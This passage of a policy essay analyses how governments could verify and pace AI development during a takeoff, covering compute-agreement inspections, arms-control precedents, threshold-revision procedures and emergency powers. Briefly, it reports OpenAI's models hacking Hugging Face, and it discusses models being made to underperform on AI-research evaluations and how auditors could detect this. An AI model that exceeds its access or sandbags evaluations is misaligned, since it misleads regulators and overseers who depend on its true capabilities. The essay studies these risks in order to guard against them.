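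This objection also applies to the MIRI agreement, though less strongly, because that agreement bans the research itself. Neither design could reliably detect superhuman AI that ran on a handful of chips. The possibility of such AI is a weak reason to leave large data centres unmonitored, because it is speculative, while AI that needs a large data centre is a present concern.

Plan A would have the world build huge amounts of compute while limiting how companies use it for research. Forethought's Davidson compares this buildup to dry tinder, because companies could turn all of the compute to research at once if the agreement collapsed. If compute had grown 100-fold by then, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months would take less than two.

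The planned safeguard is to make the data centres easy to destroy. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 quotes the scenario's example, in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese chips, but China would destroy them first. The same would happen to the American chips in Mongolia.

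This arrangement requires each country to put very valuable property where its rival can reach it, and it doesn't protect against chips that a country keeps at home. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious danger and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. If either verification or the threat is in doubt, it would be safer to restrict the supply of compute, as one participant in the discussion proposes. That would leave less compute for a later takeoff, but a covert project would not be as far behind.

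### What arms control can teach

Three organisations give an idea of what inspection takes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and oversaw the destruction of declared stockpiles. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions. The figures are approximate and describe the early 2020s.

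| Organisation | States | Sites | Inspectors | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, for its inspection work | 190 with agreements | 1,300 under inspection | 280 | €150 million |
| OPCW | 193 | 5,000 industrial plants open to inspection, with about 240 inspections a year | Over 100 | €80 million |
| CTBTO | 187 signatories | 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories | None permanently | $130 million |

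If all 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 were in data centres of 50,000 each, there would be 320 sites. Stationing ten resident inspectors at each would require 3,200 people, more than eleven times the IAEA's inspectorate. At $300,000 per person, they would cost $960 million a year. As with national regulators, recruiting the staff would be harder than funding them, especially since every government would have to trust the inspectors.

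The IAEA is the usual model for AI proposals, and its inspectors have experience looking for undeclared facilities. They can weigh and seal uranium, but a chip can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one in seconds and leave no physical trace. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month, which would be a third of a three-month takeoff. The five official nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily and at selected sites, whereas the United States and China would have to be the most closely inspected members of an AI agreement.

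The OPCW's work resembles the MIRI agreement's search of many ordinary businesses. But it carries out only about 240 inspections a year, so the average plant would wait roughly 20 years for a visit. That may be often enough to detect a chemical weapons programme, which needs distinctive equipment and leaves residues, but it is far too infrequent to catch a training run that lasts three months. Members can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none had done so by the early 2020s, which suggests that governments are reluctant to use such a power.

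The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization shows that members can monitor the world for nuclear tests without entering anyone's facilities. Its stations detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. But a nuclear explosion sends shock waves through the Earth, and a training run gives off no comparable signal. The treaty also has not entered into force thirty years after it opened for signature, because several states that must ratify it have not. An AI agreement with a similar requirement could easily take effect only after takeoff.

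A better precedent for a small agreement may be the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Each could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The two states negotiated directly, without waiting for a hundred other states, and the missiles they had to count were large. Data centres are also large and few, but counting them does not show what their chips are doing.

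### Agreements of two, ten and a hundred states

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the two countries that have received about 82 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next closest developer would take a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the two could therefore be enough for a takeoff lasting 3 or even 18 months, if both also stopped their companies from moving work to data centres abroad.

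An agreement among ten states could also cover the rest of the chip supply chain and the main foreign hosts of large data centres. Because few companies make advanced AI chips, an agreement that included Taiwan's authorities, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could let its members track new chips from the factory to the data centre. In a slow takeoff, tracking new chips would matter more than searching for old ones.

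A rule as strict as the MIRI agreement's would need a hundred states. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suited to advanced AI development in only 32 countries. The main duties of the other 68 members would be to report chip imports, pass national laws and let inspectors investigate suspicions. Even this limited role takes time to organise. The chemical weapons treaty took over a decade to negotiate, then more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature.

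| Members | What verification would need | Could it be ready before the end of a 3-month takeoff? | Before the end of an 18-month takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lists of data centres, resident inspectors, intelligence, then taps and sensors | Only a crude halt, and only with advance preparation | Probably, if work on the equipment began at the start |
| 10 | The same, plus joint control of chip factories and foreign data centres | No, unless the members had already agreed | Possibly, for large sites |
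| 100 | An international inspectorate, national laws and a search for small clusters | No | Very unlikely |

These judgements assume that governments begin serious work when takeoff begins. If the technical layers take one to two years, they would be ready at least nine months after the end of a three-month takeoff. In an 18-month takeoff, they would be ready somewhere between six months before the end and six months after it. If preparation takes five years, it would finish only as a five-year takeoff ends.

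A complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit on use. If both countries agreed to switch off their largest clusters, inspectors with power meters could confirm that the chips were idle without learning what they had been used for. Customers would lose their service, which makes this an emergency measure. A less drastic option in Plan A is to remove the fast network that links racks of chips. Training relies heavily on that network, but racks could probably still serve customers without it.

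Starting late would also make the agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues designed their rules to stop dangerous training, but they warn that once an AI that can automate AI research exists, inspectors must also control its use. Sixteen chips might be enough to run a copy of such a model, even though they may be far too few to train one. The AI Futures Project worries more about covert projects if the agreement begins after the Automated Coder arrives, and its scenario starts the agreement a year earlier.

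Governments can do some verification work before they agree on any limits. Scher and colleagues propose stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and only later restrict development. The United States and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres, test taps and sensors at one site in each country, and train inspectors. Neither country would have to slow down to do this, and the preparation could shorten the delay before a slowdown if they later decided on one.

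## Changing the scope as evidence about takeoff arrives

A government has to decide whom a compute rule covers before it knows how long takeoff will last. Its first choice may be wrong, so it also has to decide what evidence would justify a change and make sure it can change the law in time.

### Two ways to get the scope wrong

If a government's rules cover only the three leading companies and takeoff is slow, developers outside the rules have years to reach dangerous capabilities. If the rules cover eighty developers and takeoff is fast, inspectors spend much of their time on companies that cannot catch up, and the larger system may not be in operation until takeoff is over.

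The EU's evaluation unit, for example, had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would be twelve people per company if the unit oversaw three companies, but three per company if it oversaw the twelve developers known to be above the EU's threshold in mid-2025.

An example with invented losses shows how to compare the two errors. The losses are harms in arbitrary units and include the cost of compliance.

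| | Loss if takeoff is fast | Loss if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule (three companies) | 20 | 50 |
| Broad rule (eighty developers) | 60 | 30 |

If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the narrow rule has an expected loss of 20p + 50(1 − p) and the broad rule 60p + 30(1 − p). The broad rule is better until p reaches one third, where the two losses are equal, and the narrow rule is better above that. At 40 percent, the expected loss is 38 under the narrow rule and 42 under the broad one.

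The switching point is the narrow rule's extra loss in a slow takeoff (20 here), divided by the sum of that and the broad rule's extra loss in a fast one (40). It moves a lot when the losses change. If uncovered followers would do much more damage, raising the narrow rule's loss in a slow takeoff to 90, the broad rule is better until a fast takeoff is 60 percent likely. Supervising the leaders more closely than everyone else also helps the broad rule. If closer supervision cut the broad rule's loss in a fast takeoff from 60 to 30, the switching point would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

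A government can also start with a narrow rule and widen it later. Suppose this approach loses 22 in a fast takeoff, because preparing to widen the rule takes some effort, and 35 in a slow one, because the wider rule arrives a little late. It is then the best choice when the probability of a fast takeoff is between 12 and 88 percent. If the law takes so long to change that the loss in a slow takeoff is 48, that range shrinks to between 32 and 50 percent. Most of the benefit of flexibility therefore depends on how quickly the government can act on new evidence.

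### Signs that should change the scope

Four measurements would tell a regulator most of what it needs, but nobody seems to publish all four regularly.

| Measurement | Reason to widen coverage | Reason to concentrate on the leaders | Who publishes it, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI research | The speed-up levels off | It keeps growing, mostly at the leading companies | METR made one detailed measurement, at Anthropic, in October 2026 |
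| Lags of the fifth and tenth developers | They shrink, or stay well below the expected length of takeoff | They grow beyond it | Nobody regularly. A regulator could estimate them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new models come out |
| Leaders' share of the world's compute | It falls | It rises | Epoch AI, occasionally. Its estimates for the five largest developers are for December 2025 |
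| Cheapest training run that reaches a set capability | Its cost falls to what many developers can afford | It stays too expensive for followers | Nobody regularly, though researchers sometimes estimate how fast such costs fall |

The tenth developer's lag is useful because the leaders can be close together while everyone else is far behind. If the fifth developer is 5 months behind and the tenth is 30 months behind, a regulator who expects an 18-month takeoff has to cover the fifth but not the tenth. If the tenth developer's lag fell to 14 months, the regulator would have to cover all ten.

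Evidence should change the scope only if it moves the probability of a fast takeoff past the switching point. Suppose a regulator puts that probability at 40 percent and thinks a large measured speed-up has an 80 percent chance of appearing before a fast takeoff and a 30 percent chance before a slow one. Seeing the speed-up raises the probability to 64 percent, and not seeing it lowers it to 16 percent. With a switching point of one third, the regulator would choose the narrow rule in the first case and the broader rule in the second. If the chances were 60 and 50 percent instead, the probability would be 44 percent with the speed-up and 35 percent without it, and the regulator would choose the narrow rule either way.

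METR's result at Anthropic is probably closer to the weaker kind of evidence, because its range of estimates is wide. A regulator could wait for a second measurement to confirm the first. If each had a 20 percent chance of a false alarm and their errors were independent, the chance of two false alarms would be only 4 percent. But if the second measurement took three months, a three-month takeoff would be over by the time it arrived.

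Companies could also manipulate the measurements. The AI Futures Project warns that they might make their models do badly on tests of AI research. It thinks regulators could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and having AI auditors check the company's research for attempts to train models to do badly. It also recommends including some private tests in any official index, so that companies cannot train for them.

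A regulator should start changing the law before a measurement reaches the danger level. Suppose the cheapest run that reaches some dangerous capability costs $40 million, the cost is falling fourfold a year, and dozens of developers could afford $10 million. All of them will be able to train such a model in twelve months, so a regulator that needs nine months to change the threshold has to begin within three.

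Evidence for concentrating on the leaders is easier to act on than evidence for covering more companies, because a regulator can reassign its inspectors without changing the law but usually cannot start inspecting a company that the law leaves out. This favours giving the regulator authority over more developers than it expects to supervise closely. However, companies that nobody inspects may still have to file reports and pay lawyers.

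### Thresholds that a regulator can revise

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when this is necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not need a new act of parliament.

Under *Chapter XI* of the AI Act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the change within three months, and can extend that period by another three. The change can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. If drafting and consultation took three months, a new threshold would usually take effect after six to nine months.

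Changing the threshold would take six to nine months, which is two to three times as long as a three-month takeoff. In an 18-month takeoff, the new threshold would apply for at least half the period. Of the eight imaginary developers that enter such a takeoff, the two with lags of 12 and 14 months would enter after the change even if it took nine months.

The Commission has so far taken longer to decide whether to update the threshold than the update procedure would take. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states on an update that September, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by April 2026. The official text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

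Regulators can also revise a threshold upward, which shrinks coverage. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. A higher threshold might be sensible if models just above 10^25 FLOP proved harmless, but a government could make the same request to protect a domestic company that was catching up.

American agencies can act faster if Congress lets them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. BIS's November rule on rented compute was an interim final rule, and it took effect within days. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would allow 180 days for each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). If a three-month takeoff began at the start of those 180 days, it could end three months before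 the rules existed.

A legislature could also have a threshold adjust automatically as algorithms improve, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency" would then fall every year. But there is no agreed way to measure efficiency. An estimate of 1.8-fold progress a year would lower the threshold to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, while an estimate of 5.3-fold would lower it to 6.7 × 10^22. The choice of estimate could decide whether the law covered dozens of developers or hundreds.

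### Designating individual models and developers

The EU can also act on individual models. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The article sets no minimum waiting period, so a designation could take weeks if the evidence were ready. The company must wait at least six months to request a reassessment, by which time a three-month takeoff would be over.

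Designating individual models is a good way to cover one unusually efficient developer without covering everyone who uses as much compute. It works less well for a company that trains a new model every few weeks, since the Commission would have to designate each one. A law for a fast takeoff should let the regulator designate a whole developer, including models the developer has not trained yet.

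When designating companies, the regulator could miss a secretive laboratory or pick a company for political reasons. Requiring published criteria and a quick appeal would help prevent political choices, but if an appeal suspended the designation, a fast takeoff could be over before the appeal was decided.

### Automatic reviews and expiry dates

SB 53 requires yearly reviews, with the first due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department can recommend new definitions to the legislature but cannot change them itself.

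The department accepted public submissions for the first review until 1 June 2026, almost two months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs. The department can still consider these events on its own, since the law requires it to assess recent evidence. But if the legislature passed an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definitions would take effect in January 2028, 19 months after submissions closed.

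On average, six months would pass between new evidence appearing and the next annual report, and another twelve before the resulting law took effect. This 18-month delay is as long as an entire medium-length takeoff. A yearly review suits a takeoff that lasts several years, but in a shorter one California would need another way to act.

Still, American agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval, according to a survey cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Every agency questioned said periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time. Deadlines alone don't guarantee timely action, though. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, more than two months late.

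Some lawmakers would rather have rules expire. Under a draft federal bill, the transparency and audit duties for frontier developers would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. An expiry date would remove pointless duties if the danger never appeared. But if the bill became law in January 2027 and a five-year takeoff began a year later, the duties would end two years into the takeoff, just as more followers were arriving. A safer design would keep the duties in force until Congress voted to remove them.

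Legislatures can amend AI laws faster than a yearly review suggests. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Lawmakers introduced an amendment in January 2026, and the governor signed it in March. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027, about a year after the amendment was introduced. The EU took about three years to pass its original AI Act but under eight months to amend it, from a proposal on 19 November 2025 to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July.

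### Emergency powers

Emergency powers are the surest way to act within a three-month takeoff. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission lists the powers it has had since 2 August 2026. They include requiring a developer to reduce a model's risks and asking the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would do little against a company that never sold its best model and used it only for research, so the power to require risk reduction may matter more.

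In the United States, a bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers about four weeks, until 31 December, to hire outside safety auditors, which suggests that the executive can move quickly.

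Acting quickly causes problems if the government has not prepared. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a reported vulnerability, LawAI objected that the department had improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI and given the company no due process. LawAI takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but it wants Congress to write a proper procedure before the next emergency.

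| Legal means | Likely time to take effect | In a 3-month takeoff | In an 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Days to weeks | In time | In time |
| Interim final rule | Days to weeks, once drafted | Probably in time | In time |
| Designation of one model or developer | Weeks to months | In time if the evidence is ready | In time |
| Delegated act in the EU | 6 to 9 months | Too late | In time for the later followers |
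| Ordinary legislation | 8 months to 3 years | Too late | In time only if it is quick |
| Yearly review followed by legislation | 12 to 24 months | Too late | Probably too late |

The fastest powers are also the easiest to abuse, since they let a few officials act before anyone can check their reasons. One compromise is an emergency order that expires after 60 days unless a court or the legislature approves it. The regulator could use that time to prepare a designation or a new threshold. In a three-month takeoff, a single order would last for two thirds of the takeoff, so the approval procedure would have to be fast too.

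### Starting at home and adding other states

A government can start most quickly with companies it already has authority over. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the leading American companies and extending the rules to other countries as early as possible. In its scenario *AI 2040*, an international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but the project acknowledges that starting at home may work better in practice.

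A domestic rule gives auditors experience they could later use abroad. China might also adopt similar limits because it wants AI to be safe. If it does not, the United States can speed up again before it loses its lead. The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start it sooner, but all favour trying a moderate version now, partly because governments might still be arguing over whether AI had reached that milestone when more dangerous AI appeared.

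The main objection is still that the United States would be slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports an economic obstacle, because roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to optimism about AI. According to Fudan University, Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a joint, verified pause by companies in several countries. A national rule solves part of this problem because it binds all the leading American companies at once, but it does not bind anyone in China.

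The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic pacing can provide about a year before China catches up, while verification equipment for an agreement may take one to two years to develop. If governments began developing the equipment only after six months of domestic pacing, it would be ready 6 to 18 months after that year ended. They would have to begin by the first day of pacing to have a reasonable chance of moving directly from domestic pacing to an agreement. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two countries to take up the subject in talks that September.

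Some domestic rules would need changing before other states joined. The United States can choose its own auditors, but China would also have to agree to them if it joined. The United States also has little reason to make its companies publish all their research while China publishes nothing. Both countries might accept full publication under an agreement, because it would make cheating easier to detect. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would go further: a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the research itself.

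### How delay could speed up a later takeoff

A long slowdown could make the eventual takeoff faster if companies keep buying chips that they are not allowed to use for research. Davidson raises this worry about dry tinder in Plan A, but it applies to any such slowdown. The AI Futures Project accepts that an international agreement could end in a very fast takeoff for this reason.

Gan's model of pacing, in which a company's compute doubles every six months, indicates roughly how large the effect is. The table shows what happens to an 18-month takeoff if the company first pauses research, then resumes it at full speed.

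| Length of pause | Takeoff after the pause | Months from the start of the pause to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 |
| 12 months | 11 months | 23 |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 31 |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 40 |

The pause still postpones the end of takeoff in every row. But after a three-year pause, a takeoff that would have been fairly slow is almost as short as the fast ones, and governments would have far less time to respond during it. If the pause bound only the leading companies, many followers would have caught up by then, so the takeoff could be fast and involve many actors.

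Gloor (2023) stated an early version of this worry in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* and mostly rejected it. Gloor separates a ramp-up phase, when developers can still quickly increase their spending on training, from a later phase, when they already spend as much as they are willing to. In the later phase, training runs grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy expands. Reaching that phase sooner could make takeoff slower, because nobody would have a large reserve of money left to spend on compute.

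This works only if AI that transforms the world needs so much compute that it arrives after the ramp-up. If it arrives during the ramp-up, hurrying mainly brings it forward, since developers have plenty of room to spend more either way. Someone who opposes limits on these grounds must either be confident that such AI is far away or argue that a better outcome if it is far away is worth a worse one if it is near. Gloor doubts both, because slowing too late could be irreversible while slowing too early might do little harm.

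Events since 2023 mostly support Gloor's reply. AI has begun to speed up AI research while the leading companies' spending is still growing several-fold a year, so takeoff seems to be approaching during the spending ramp-up. But Gloor was discussing limits on the largest training runs. If a rule lets companies keep accumulating chips for years, they build up a reserve of hardware as well as money, and they can put hardware to use much faster than money.

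Gloor also accepts that limits could let others catch up and make the frontier more multipolar, but thinks people overstate this drawback because high compute costs would keep most newcomers out. This argument was more convincing for a limit on everyone's largest training runs than it is for a domestic rule that leaves Chinese developers free to continue.

Governments can reduce the danger by limiting new chips as well as research, or by lifting the limits gradually. In Gan's model, a company has four times as many chips after a one-year pause. If the government let research resume with 12.5 percent of the new total, instead of the usual half, the company would use as many chips for research as it did before the pause. Keeping the share at that level would restore the original 18-month takeoff, a year late. The other 87.5 percent could serve customers or run safety research, but those chips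 would be available for a much faster takeoff if the government lifted the limit.
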